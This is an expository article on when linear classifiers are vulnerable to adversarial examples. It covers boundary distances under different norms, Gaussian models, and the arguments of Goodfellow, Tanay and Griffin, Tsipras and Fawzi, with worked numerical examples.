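# When linear classifiers are, and are not, vulnerable to adversarial examples

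## Linear classifiers and how far an input lies from their boundary

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives the wrong answer on it. The best-known cases are images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moved the pixel values of a photograph up or down by 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, changed its answer, though a person would see no difference between the two pictures. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, still describes adversarial examples as a fundamental vulnerability of deep learning systems.

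Deep networks are hard to analyse, so much of the dispute about what causes adversarial examples concerns much simpler linear classifiers, which divide their inputs with a flat boundary. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, attributed them to classifiers too inflexible for their task, which for a flat boundary means classes whose averages lie close together. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, attributed them to a boundary that tilts towards the data. All of them can do exact calculations in the linear case with only a few tools.

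In their textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2025) call x′ an adversarial example to x if x′ lies within a stated distance of x, the two have the same true class, and the classifier labels x correctly and x′ incorrectly. The true class must be the same because if a change to a picture of a 3 really turns it into a 7, a classifier that now answers "7" has made no mistake.

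### The classifier and two ways to fit it

An input x is a list of d numbers. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, d is 784 and the numbers are brightnesses. A linear classifier has a weight vector w, with one weight for each of those numbers, and an intercept b. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and adds b:

score = w·x + b

The classifier assigns class +1 to inputs with a positive score and class −1 to inputs with a negative score. The inputs with score zero form the boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a flat hyperplane in more. The weight vector w is perpendicular to the boundary because any two points x₁ and x₂ on it have the same score, so w·(x₁ − x₂) = 0. The direction of w therefore determines the boundary's orientation, and b determines its position. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number rescales every score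 without changing any label, so a score of 20 is not in itself more secure than a score of 2.

Logistic regression and the support vector machine (SVM) are two standard ways to choose w and b from labelled training examples. The true label y is +1 or −1, so y times the score is positive exactly when the classifier is right. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability for class +1, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−y·score)). This loss shrinks as y·score grows but never reaches zero. The SVM uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·score), which is zero once y·score is at least 1. It also adds a penalty on the length of w, a form of regularisation whose strength the user sets. When a flat boundary can separate the training examples perfectly, the classic SVM picks the one farthest from its nearest training example. That distance is called the margin. Tanay and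 Griffin regard the two methods as "largely equivalent" and work with the SVM because its geometry is easier to interpret.

### Distance to the boundary

If an attacker adds a change δ to the input x, the score becomes w·x + b + w·δ. The change shifts the score by w·δ, which is the same for every x. The largest shift that a change of limited size can produce depends on how one measures size.

The ℓ2 norm of δ, written ‖δ‖₂, is its ordinary straight-line length. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·δ is at most ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality when δ points in the same direction as w. If the perturbation budget, the largest norm allowed for δ, is ε, an attacker can therefore shift the score by up to ε‖w‖₂.

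The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an attacker with a limit of ε can move every coordinate by up to ε at once. Moving coordinate i by ε shifts the score by ε|wᵢ|. If the attacker chooses each direction according to the sign of wᵢ, the shifts add up to ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm of w.

Hölder's inequality covers both cases. For a budget in the ℓp norm, the largest shift is ε times the ℓq norm of w, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. That ℓq norm is the dual norm: ℓ2 for ℓ2 attacks, ℓ1 for ℓ∞ attacks. To bring an input onto the boundary the attacker has to cancel its whole score, so the smallest sufficient budget is

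distance to the boundary = |w·x + b| / (dual norm of w)

Strictly, this change brings the input's score to exactly zero, and any further step in the same direction takes the input across the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues count a zero score as a changed label.

As a two-dimensional example, let w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4). The score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The ℓ2 norm of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the ℓ2 distance is 20/5 = 4, and the nearest boundary point is (0.6, 0.8). The ℓ1 norm of w is 3 + 4 = 7, so the ℓ∞ distance is 20/7, about 2.86, and lowering both coordinates by that amount gives (0.14, 1.14), also on the boundary. Each perturbation is the smallest only in its own norm. The ℓ2 perturbation lowers the second coordinate by 3.2, which is more than 2.86, and the ℓ∞ perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of about 4.04, slightly more than 4.

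A claim that a classifier is fragile is incomplete unless the norm is specified. The choice of norm makes little difference in two dimensions, but it can matter a great deal with more coordinates. If all d weights have the same magnitude, ‖w‖₁ is √d times ‖w‖₂, so for a 784-pixel image the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is 1/28 of the ℓ2 distance. If only one weight is nonzero, the two distances are equal.

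Researchers can calculate an input's exact distance from the boundary of a linear classifier. For a neural network, they usually have to search for a small change to the input that alters the predicted class, and the size of that change is only an upper limit on the true distance.

### Averages, accuracies and scales

Fawzi and colleagues measure a classifier's average robustness ρ as the mean ℓ2 distance to the boundary over all inputs. For a linear classifier, this is the mean of |w·x + b|/‖w‖₂. An SVM's margin is instead the smallest distance over the training examples. ρ does not depend on the true labels, so an input far on the wrong side of the boundary raises it just as much as one equally far on the right side. A classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust by this measure but useless, so a high ρ is valuable only if the classifier is also accurate.

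Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified inputs that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after the worst change within the budget ε. For a linear classifier, an input counts towards robust accuracy when y(w·x + b) exceeds ε times the dual norm of w, which means that it lies on the correct side of the boundary and farther than ε from it. Two classifiers can have the same average distance ρ but different robust accuracy. For example, if both label everything correctly, but one has every input at distance 2 and the other has half its inputs at 0.01 and half at 3.99, then both have ρ = 2. Under an ℓ2 budget of 1, the first has a robust accuracy of 100% and the second 50%.

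These distances mean little until they are compared with something. The distance of 4 in the worked example is large compared with the input's length of 5, but it would be tiny if inputs of the other class were typically a thousand units away. Fawzi and colleagues use the distance between classes as their scale. They measure the distance from each training input to the closest training input of the opposite class, and call the average of these distances κ. For handwritten 4s and 5s from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, κ is 0.72 when every image is scaled to length 1. They explicitly assume that a change ten times smaller than κ would not alter the true class, as a person would judge it.

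Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should not respond to an ℓ∞ change smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, because an 8-bit image discards anything finer. On MNIST, however, they use a budget of 0.25 of the range, reasoning that the pixels are essentially "ink" or "no ink" and that people can still read the altered digits easily. A change that large would be obvious in a photograph. Neither norm follows human perception closely. Tanay and Griffin point out that changing one corner pixel by ε and changing every pixel by ε have the same ℓ∞ size, though people would not find them equally noticeable.

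Another scale is the class-mean distance ‖m₊ − m₋‖₂, where m₊ and m₋ are the mean inputs of classes +1 and −1. Fawzi and colleagues treat it as a measure of how distinguishable the classes are. The two means also define the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class with the closer mean and needs no optimisation. It is linear because the ‖x‖₂² terms cancel when the two squared distances are compared, leaving a weight vector m₊ − m₋ and an intercept (‖m₋‖₂² − ‖m₊‖₂²)/2. Its boundary bisects the segment between the means at a right angle. For 3s against 7s, its weight vector, displayed as an image, is the average 3 minus the average 7. Tanay and Griffin use this classifier as their reference point and measure other linear classifiers by the angle between their weight vectors and m₊ − m₋, which they call the deviation angle. It is also called the tilting angle.

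### A model in which robust accuracy has a formula

Exact statements about robust accuracy are rarely possible for real images, so theorists often use the two-Gaussian model. In its balanced form, each label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input follows a Gaussian distribution with mean μ for class +1 and −μ for class −1. Both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the data spread in each direction and how the coordinates vary together. The distance between the class means is 2‖μ‖₂, and the nearest centroid classifier has weight vector μ (or any positive multiple of it) and no intercept.

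Consider any linear classifier without an intercept. The quantity y(w·x), positive when the answer is right, is a weighted sum of Gaussian coordinates and so is itself Gaussian. Its mean is w·μ and its variance is wᵀΣw, in both classes, because the symmetry of the model cancels the sign of y. The worst attack lowers this quantity by ε times the dual norm of w. The answer survives if what remains is still positive, and the probability of that is

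robust accuracy = Φ( (w·μ − ε × dual norm of w) / √(wᵀΣw) )

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Setting ε to zero gives the standard accuracy. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, state the result for every ℓp budget with p at least 1, and it holds for unequal class sizes too.

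For example, suppose there are 100 coordinates, every entry of μ is 0.2, and the coordinates vary independently with standard deviation 1. For the nearest centroid classifier, w·μ is 4 and √(wᵀΣw) is 2, so standard accuracy is Φ(2), about 97.7%. The ℓ1 norm of w is 20, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, a tenth of a coordinate's standard deviation, reduces the numerator by 0.1 × 20, from 4 to 2. Robust accuracy is then Φ(1), about 84%. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 lowers it to 50%, while an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 leaves it at about 97%.

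An attacker who can shift an input by the whole of μ can move both clouds onto the same centre, so every classifier is reduced to a coin toss, whatever the choice of w. Kumano, who studies ℓ2 attacks, therefore keeps the budget below ‖μ‖₂. Under that condition, the most robust classifier of any kind in this model is linear. This makes the model a fair place to test claims about linearity, at least for ℓ2 attacks, because a curved boundary could not remove any fragility left in the best linear classifier.

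### What "linearity suffices" would mean

Goodfellow and colleagues write in their introduction that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is "sufficient to cause adversarial examples". After presenting their argument, they conclude only that a simple linear model "can have adversarial examples" if its input has enough dimensions. Tanay and Griffin dispute the first, stronger claim.

Taken literally, "sufficient" means that beyond some number of dimensions, every linear classifier with high standard accuracy has low robust accuracy under a budget that is small on a sensible scale. One accurate and robust linear classifier refutes this, provided that the same construction still works as the number of dimensions grows. A single counterexample would not refute the weaker claim that linear classifiers fitted in the usual ways are mostly fragile on the kinds of data people actually classify.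 Testing that claim requires measurements on real data and a way to tell whether the fragile classifiers are fragile because they are linear or because of something else they have in common.

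## The claim that linearity in many dimensions is enough

Goodfellow and colleagues start from changes too small for an 8-bit image to record, which a classifier should ignore if the classes are well separated. An attacker who makes such a change in every coordinate can still shift the score by up to ε‖w‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues write this shift as εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of coordinates (d above). The perturbation's ℓ∞ size is ε for any n, but the shift grows in proportion to n. They conclude that in a high-dimensional problem many tiny changes to the input can add up to one large change in the output.

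For example, suppose the average weight is 0.1 and ε is 1/255. With 784 inputs, as in a small digit image, the attacker can move the score by about 0.3. With 150,528 inputs, as in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the attacker can move it by about 59.

The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only how the shift grows with n. The label changes only if the shift is larger than the input's original score, and the argument does not restrict how that score depends on n. If the score also grows in proportion to n, extra coordinates give the attacker no advantage. Most of the disagreement about the linear explanation is over how the score depends on n.

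### The experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues' main evidence on linear models comes from a logistic regression trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on unmodified digits to 99% when they moved every pixel by 0.25 of the brightness range in the more damaging direction. They also attacked a softmax classifier, which extends logistic regression to several classes, trained on all ten digits. It misclassified 99.9% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 79.3%.

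So an accurate linear classifier, fitted in a standard way, can fail on nearly every adversarially perturbed input. This is weak evidence about the effect of dimension, because both classifiers had 784 inputs, and a test at one size cannot show that fragility grows with size. The perturbation budget was also about 64 times the 1/255 that motivated the argument, so the point about sensor precision does not apply to this result.

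Karpathy (2015), in *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, tried the same thing on photographs. Karpathy took 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and shrank them to 64 by 64 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each image has 12,288 inputs. Karpathy then trained a linear classifier with a separate weight vector for each category. Adding a small multiple of the goldfish weights to an image makes it score highly as a goldfish, without any search.

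The best of these classifiers put the right category first for only 3.0% of images. That is thirty times better than guessing, but it leaves few correct classifications for an attack to change. Comparing versions trained with different amounts of regularisation is more informative. A strongly regularised version had smooth weights and 1.6% accuracy, and its fooling images looked noticeably different from the originals. A version with very little regularisation reached 2.8%, and its fooling images were almost indistinguishable from the originals, yet it assigned them to the wrong class with 100% confidence. Both versions are linear and have 12,288 inputs, so neither linearity nor dimension can explain the difference.

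Karpathy also works through an example with ten coordinates. The inputs are whole numbers between −4 and 5, and every weight is +1 or −1. The positive products of weight and input add up to +10 and the negative ones to −13, so the score is −3 and the classifier gives class +1 a probability of about 5%. Moving every coordinate by 0.5 in the direction of its weight's sign adds 5 to the score, which raises it to 2 and the probability to 88%. The attack works because the original contributions nearly cancel, whereas the attacker's ten contributions all have the same sign. If the original products had all been negative, the score would have been −23, and adding 5 would not have changed the predicted class.

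### A weight vector in a random direction

How far the contributions cancel depends on how the weight vector lies relative to the data. Petersen and Zech give a version of the argument in which w points in a random direction, with all directions equally likely. To reverse the sign of the score while keeping its size, an attacker needs an ℓ∞ change of 2|w·x|/‖w‖₁. The numerator is at most 2‖w‖₂‖x‖₂, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In many dimensions a random direction almost always has weights of broadly similar size, which makes ‖w‖₁ about 0.8√d times ‖w‖₂. The change required is therefore at most about

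2.5 × ‖x‖₂ / √d

This becomes small as d grows, as long as x has a "moderate" Euclidean norm. The bound holds even if x and w are related.

The proviso matters for images. If a typical pixel has brightness 0.5, then ‖x‖₂ is 0.5√d, and the √d cancels. The bound becomes 1.25, which is uninformative because it exceeds the whole brightness range.

Assuming that w is unrelated to x restores a useful bound, but this shows only that most flat boundaries in a high-dimensional space pass close to a given image, not that accurate ones do. Under this assumption, positive and negative contributions to w·x mostly cancel, so |w·x| is typically only about ‖w‖₂‖x‖₂/√d, and the required change shrinks as 1/√d, even for images. But weights chosen without looking at the data give a classifier that on average does no better than chance. Training aligns w with the differences between the classes, and the more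 of the score that comes from those differences, the less it resembles a random sum.

### Enlarged digits

Tanay and Griffin object that w·x and the attacker's shift both grow in proportion to the number of pixels if the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as an image gets larger. The ratio between them therefore stays the same.

They tested this on 3s and 7s by enlarging the images from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 with linear interpolation, which gave each image 51 times as many pixels. They also added random noise between -0.05 and 0.05 to every pixel at both sizes. A linear SVM had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. To make it misclassify 99% of the test digits, they needed a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones.

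The changes to the digits look equally large at either image size, even though these figures make the large images seem nearly seven times as robust. The figures differ because a perturbation that changes every pixel by a fixed amount has an ℓ2 norm proportional to the square root of the number of pixels. Dividing by those square roots, 28 and 200, gives a root-mean-square change of 0.164 per pixel for the small images and 0.155 for the large ones.

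The experiment rules out the idea that the number of coordinates by itself makes a linear classifier fragile, but it doesn't test the effect of added detail. Interpolation calculates each new pixel from the old ones, so apart from the noise the large images contain nothing that the small ones lack. Someone defending the linear explanation could fairly reply that it concerns images with more real detail, such as the texture a better camera records, which a classifier can use. The level of regularisation may matter too. Tanay and Griffin mention that less of it would have given a lower error rate, and a less regularised SVM might have made more use of the 40,000 noisy pixels. Their later paper, *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018), makes a more general claim, that adversarial examples exist when the boundary lies close to the data, whatever the dimension of the image space.

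### Three ways to add coordinates

The two-Gaussian model shows what extra coordinates do. For a classifier without an intercept that puts the class mean μ on the correct side, the ℓ∞ distance from μ to the boundary is w·μ/‖w‖₁. Written out, this is

(|w₁|s₁ + … + |w_d|s_d) / (|w₁| + … + |w_d|)

where sᵢ is the i-th entry of μ, with its sign reversed if wᵢ is negative. So the distance is a weighted average of how strongly the individual coordinates separate the classes, and each coordinate counts in proportion to the size of its weight. An average does not shrink merely because it has more terms. It shrinks if the classifier puts weight on coordinates that separate the classes less well than the ones it already uses.

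If each pixel is replaced with a b by b block of identical pixels, and its weight is divided equally among the b² copies, every image keeps its score. The ℓ1 norm of w stays the same, so ℓ∞ distances to the decision boundary do too. The ℓ2 norm of w falls by a factor of b, so ℓ2 distances to the boundary grow by a factor of b. The digit enlargement comes close to this, with b = 200/28, or about 7.1. The original ℓ2 distance of 4.6 should therefore grow to about 33, and the measured value was 31. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove that ℓ2 budgets also scale by b for MNIST digits with copied pixels, and their result is not limited to linear classifiers. They conclude that the primary cause of vulnerability is the distribution of the data rather than its dimension.

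Training with an ℓ2 penalty naturally divides the weight equally between identical pixels, because equal division gives the shortest weight vector that produces the same scores. But a classifier could divide the weight differently. If a pixel with weight 1 becomes two identical pixels, the classifier could give them weights of 10 and −9 instead of ½ and ½. The scores on unmodified images would stay the same, but the pair would contribute 19 to the ℓ1 norm instead of 1. Extra coordinates therefore allow fragile classifiers even when they don't make fragility necessary.

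Suppose one coordinate has mean +3 in one class and −3 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and all the other coordinates are pure noise with mean zero in both classes. The best linear classifier ignores the noise. Its accuracy is Φ(3), or 99.87%, and the class means are at a distance of 3 from its boundary in both norms, however many noise coordinates there are.

A classifier whose weights are estimated from data will do worse. With 10,000 noise coordinates and 10,000 training examples, half from each class, the nearest centroid classifier gives the useful coordinate a weight of about 3 (after halving the difference between the class averages). Each noise coordinate also gets a weight by chance, with an average size of about 0.008, and together these weights add about 80 to the ℓ1 norm. Accuracy hardly changes, at 99.8%, and the ℓ2 distance falls only from 3 to about 2.85, but the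 ℓ∞ distance falls from 3 to about 0.11.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes the same effect and compares it to the chance imbalance between heads and tails in a finite run of fair coin tosses. A standard classifier treats the imbalance as information. High dimension does make a linear classifier fragile in this way, although the cause is a limited training set, since the exactly correct weights would not have this weakness.

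Now suppose there are 10,000 independent weak features, each with a mean of +0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, and a standard deviation of 1. Guessing the class from the sign of one feature is right about 51% of the time. The sum of all the features has a mean of +300 in one class and −300 in the other, with a standard deviation of 100, so standard accuracy is Φ(3), again 99.87%. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, which is 3% of a feature's standard deviation, can shift the sum by 0.03 × 10,000 = 300 and reduce accuracy to 50%. A budget of 0.06 reduces it to 0.13%.

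The εmn argument works here as Goodfellow and his co-authors intended. If the number of coordinates d grows and the mean of each shrinks as 3/√d, standard accuracy stays at 99.87%, but the ℓ∞ budget needed to reduce accuracy to 50% falls from 0.3 for 100 coordinates to 0.003 for a million. The budget falls because the initial score grows only as √d, while the attacker's shift for a given ε grows as d. The ℓ2 budget needed is 3 for every d, so the classifier does not become more fragile in that norm.

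In this example the fragility comes from the data, not from linearity. A shift of 0.03 in every coordinate equals the class mean μ, and a shift that large defeats any classifier, linear or not.

### A strong feature among weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues add a single reliable coordinate to a model of this kind, so a classifier can use either that coordinate or the others. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first coordinate equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. The other d coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is on the order of 1/√d. A classifier that averages these d coordinates and ignores the first is more than 99% accurate when η is at least 3/√d. Adversarial perturbations with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η reduce its accuracy to below 1%.

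The paper also proves that any classifier, linear or not, with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) under a budget of 2η or more. With p = 0.95, this limit is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

The proof depends on making members of one class look like members of the other. The first coordinate alone gives 95% accuracy, so to do much better a classifier has to follow the weak coordinates in the 5% of cases where the first one is wrong. Suppose an attacker takes an input from class +1 whose first coordinate is right and subtracts 2η from each weak coordinate. The weak coordinates then have mean −η, so the input is statistically identical to a member of class −1 whose first coordinate is wrong. A very accurate classifier assigns nearly all such inputs to class −1, so it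 misclassifies nearly all the inputs altered this way.

The same model also contains a robust linear classifier, which puts all its weight on the first coordinate. Its standard and robust accuracy are both 95% for any budget below 1. With 10,000 weak coordinates and η = 0.04, a budget of 0.08 defeats the classifier based on weak coordinates, but the robust one keeps its accuracy at budgets up to 12 times as large. Both classifiers are linear and receive the same 10,001 inputs. However, training a standard SVM does not produce the robust one. For η of at least 4/√d and p of at most 0.975, Tsipras and colleagues prove that the SVM with a weight vector of length 1 has more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy under a budget of 2η. This holds even when the SVM is fitted to the true distribution rather than to a sample, so more data would not help here.

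*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) gives a related result for losses that are linear in the features. In that case, the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is due entirely to the non-robust features, so there is no trade-off without them.

Real digits show a similar pattern. Tsipras and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 5s from 7s, and its test accuracy fell from 92% to 15% under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.2. The classifier had put weight even on pixels barely correlated with the label. They then trained ordinary linear classifiers on only the most strongly correlated pixels and gradually added weaker ones. Beyond a certain point, each addition raised standard accuracy and lowered robustness. Each addition also raised the number of inputs, so the result is consistent with the dimension argument, but the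 weakness of the added pixels explains it better. Adding copies of existing pixels would have raised the number of inputs just as much without making the classifier more fragile in ℓ∞.

### A robust linear classifier with 10,000 inputs

Tanay and Griffin built a problem to show that linear behaviour is not sufficient. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, with every pixel between 0 and 1, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. They trained a linear SVM on 5,000 images of each class, and it separated both the training images and new ones perfectly. Its weights were close to zero on the left half and close to 1 across the right half.

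If the weights are exactly 0 and 1, the score is the total brightness of the right half minus 2,500. It is 2,500 for a white half and −2,500 for a black one. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey, changing each of its 5,000 pixels by 0.5. The ℓ∞ distance is 0.5, half the brightness range, and the ℓ2 distance is 0.5 × √5,000, or about 35.4.

The εmn formula is still correct here. With a budget of 1/255, an attacker can shift the score by 5,000/255, or about 20, which is less than 1% of what is needed. Even a budget of 0.25, which defeated logistic regression on the 3s and 7s, lets the attacker move an image only halfway to the boundary. Making the images larger doesn't help the attacker. At 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is still 0.5, and the ℓ2 distance grows to about 354.

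A person would also place the boundary where the classifier does, because an image on the boundary has a grey right half, which is neither black nor white. If the attacker keeps changing the image in the same direction until the score has fully reversed, the image becomes a genuine member of the other class.

This example refutes the literal claim that linearity in many dimensions is sufficient for vulnerability, because the classifier is linear, accurate and robust, and the construction works at any size. The classifier is robust because the problem has 10,000 dimensions in name only, since the right half is a single pixel copied 5,000 times and the left half is 5,000 irrelevant coordinates. The example is still a valid counterexample because the dimension argument considers only the number of coordinates. The classifier's robustness also depends on clean training data and suitable regularisation,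 and Tanay and Griffin themselves call the problem very artificial. Their broader complaint is that the linear explanation gives no way to predict which classes of images will suffer from adversarial examples.

### Real images at higher resolution

Photographs probably lie between the cases of copied pixels and weak features. Neighbouring pixels are often nearly the same, and more so at higher resolution, but higher resolution also adds detail. The experiments that vary the resolution of natural images use deep networks, so they are only indirect evidence about linear classifiers.

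Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank high-resolution images to several smaller sizes and attacked a range of networks at each size, including some designed to be robust. As resolution increased, attacks needed less distortion to reach the same success rate. This is a fairer test of the dimension argument than enlarged digits, because the larger images contained real extra detail, and the result favours Goodfellow and his co-authors. We would also expect this result if networks pick up weak features in the fine detail, though the experiment doesn't show that this is the reason.

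An earlier study, *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019), got a less consistent result. It tested networks trained on digits, house numbers and small photographs, resized by interpolation. Robustness generally fell as the images grew, but it was also poor at the smallest sizes under every attack except one. Enlarging an image by interpolation adds no information, so any loss of robustness from enlargement alone would have to come from the networks or their training.

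The claim has some theoretical support. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel et al., 2018) proves that, for many standard architectures, random initial weights are enough to make the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, the network's equivalent of ‖w‖₁, grow as √d before training. Similarly, drawing each weight of a linear classifier at random with a standard deviation of 1/√d keeps the scores moderate and makes ‖w‖₁ about 0.8√d. This growth is slower than the εmn argument predicts, which is in proportion to d. In the paper's experiments, the dependence on dimension persisted after both ordinary and robust training, though stronger regularisation weakened it.

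Another line of argument relies on high dimension and does not need linearity at all. Shafahi and colleagues consider inputs whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1, and a class whose probability density never exceeds some number U. If a classifier assigns at most half of the input space to that class, then the share of its members that are both correctly classified and safe from an ℓ2 perturbation of size ε is at most

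U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

With U = 2 and ε = 1, this is about 0.06%. The formula does not depend on the number of coordinates, so an ℓ2 budget of 1 suffices for an image of any size. Spread evenly over 10,000 pixels, it changes each pixel by only 0.01.

The guarantee depends on U, the maximum density of a class, which is low only if the class's members are spread widely over the space of possible images. In the half-black, half-white problem, the right half has no spread, so the density is unbounded and the formula gives no guarantee. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes aren't widely spread either. The region that a class occupies shrinks exponentially as resolution rises, so U grows exponentially and the bound can stop guaranteeing anything. Their networks still became easier to attack at higher resolutions. They leave open whether this is due to how high-dimensional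 geometry interacts with the data or to the architecture of the networks.

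## The claim that poorly separated classes make every accurate linear classifier fragile

Fawzi and colleagues look for the cause of fragility in the data. They prove that when the average inputs of two classes are close together, every accurate linear classifier has a decision boundary close to most inputs. The result holds for any choice of weights, so no training method can avoid it. It depends on a property specific to linear classifiers: the average score over a class equals the score of the class's average input.

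### The bound and its proof

Suppose that the two classes are equally common, that the classifier has no intercept, and that no input has an ℓ2 norm above M. If the classifier's error rate is R, its average robustness satisfies

ρ ≤ ½‖m₊ − m₋‖₂ + 2MR

The first term is half the distance between the class means, which depends only on the data. The second term allows for errors and is needed because ρ also includes misclassified inputs.

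The proof compares two kinds of distance. Give each input a signed distance to the boundary, y(w·x)/‖w‖₂, which is positive if the classifier is right and negative if it is wrong. ρ is the average of the unsigned distances. The two agree for a correctly classified input. For an input misclassified at distance t, the signed distance is −t and the unsigned distance is t, a difference of 2t. Therefore

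ρ = mean signed distance + 2R × (mean distance of the misclassified inputs)

If the classes are equally common, the mean signed distance is w·(m₊ − m₋)/(2‖w‖₂), which is at most ½‖m₊ − m₋‖₂ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If the classifier has no intercept, its boundary passes through the origin, so every input is within M of the boundary and the last term is at most 2MR.

An intercept cancels out of the mean signed distance, but it moves the boundary away from the origin. A misclassified input can then be up to 2M from the boundary, which turns 2MR into 4MR. If the classes make up shares p₊ and p₋ of the data, the bound becomes

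ρ ≤ ‖p₊m₊ − p₋m₋‖₂ + M|p₊ − p₋| + 4MR

This form weakens quickly as the classes become unequal. For images scaled to length 1, a 60:40 split adds 0.2 to the bound.

Both versions follow from a lemma that also covers curved boundaries. It assumes that the distance from an input to the boundary is at most τ|f(x)|^γ, where f(x) is the score, τ is a positive constant and γ lies between 0 and 1. Then

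ρ ≤ 4^(1−γ) τ (p₊E₊ − p₋E₋ + 2R × max|f|)^γ

where E₊ and E₋ are the average scores of the two classes. For a linear classifier, γ is 1 and τ is 1/‖w‖₂. The assumption holds for a very wide range of functions, including piecewise linear ones, and many neural networks are piecewise linear. To get a number out of the lemma, however, one needs an explicit τ, and Fawzi and colleagues don't have one for deep networks.

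### A ceiling, with no floor

When ρ is small, nearly every input must be close to the decision boundary, because distances cannot be negative. If ρ is 0.1, at most a tenth of the inputs can be at a distance of 1 or more.

A large class-mean distance, however, does not guarantee that every accurate linear classifier is robust. Suppose every point is (10, 0.01) in one class and (−10, −0.01) in the other, so half the class-mean distance is just over 10. A classifier that uses only one coordinate makes no errors, but ρ is 10 if it uses the first and 0.01 if it uses the second. When there are no errors, all the slack in the bound comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz step, so it depends on the angle between w and m₊ − m₋. Tanay and Griffin base their own account of adversarial examples on this angle.

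Their robust classifier for half-black and half-white images reaches the maximum possible robustness, which is half the distance between the class means. The means differ by 1 in each of 5,000 pixels, so this limit is ½√5,000, or about 35.4, and every image is exactly that far from the boundary. The example fits this account well because its classes have very different averages.

The bound is for ℓ2 distances, but the same proof works for ℓ∞ with Hölder's inequality in place of Cauchy–Schwarz. If the classes are equally common and the classifier makes no errors, the average ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary is at most half the largest difference between the class means in any single coordinate. In the earlier example with 10,000 weak features, the means differ by 0.06 in every coordinate. Ignoring the 0.13% of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, the bound is therefore 0.03, which is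 also the ℓ∞ budget that reduced accuracy to 50%. The ℓ2 bound for the same data is 3, so the classes are well separated in ℓ2 but poorly separated in ℓ∞.

### Images of a single line

Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the bound with square images of d pixels, each containing one line, one pixel wide. The line is vertical in class +1 and horizontal in class −1. Line pixels have the value 1 and background pixels 0. They then add a small amount a to every pixel in class +1 and subtract it from every pixel in class −1.

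A person would tell the classes apart by the direction of the line, but a linear classifier can't do this. Without the brightness shift, the average vertical-line image and the average horizontal-line image are the same uniform grey, with every pixel at 1/√d, so no flat boundary separates the classes. With the shift, the class means differ by 2a in every pixel and are therefore 2a√d apart. An error-free linear classifier therefore has ρ of at most a√d.

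The most robust error-free linear classifier for this task adds up the pixel values, divides by √d and subtracts 1. Every image has √d line pixels, so the sum is √d + ad in one class and √d − ad in the other, and the scores are a√d and −a√d. The weight vector has length 1, so these scores are signed distances from the decision boundary. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the images can be arbitrarily close to the boundary, which makes even this classifier fragile.

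With 25 pixels and a = 0.02, for example, every image lies 0.1 from the boundary. An attacker can reach the boundary by darkening each pixel of a vertical-line image by 0.02, which leaves the line plainly visible. Turning the line from vertical to horizontal would require changing eight pixels by about 1 each, an ℓ2 change of about 2.8.

Fawzi and colleagues also computed the largest ρ that a linear classifier can reach at each error rate on the ten 25-pixel images, by enumerating every way a flat boundary can divide the images. Their bound equals this maximum at zero error and is somewhat too high at other error rates.

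### Why random noise does so little

The brightness classifier is fragile against an attacker but much less so against random noise. To measure this, Fawzi and colleagues take each input and find the size of noise at which a small share q of random perturbations changes the label. They then average that size over the inputs. For any linear classifier and any q below 1/12, they prove that the result lies between

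ρ√d / √(2 ln(2/q)) and ρ√d / √(1 − 12q)

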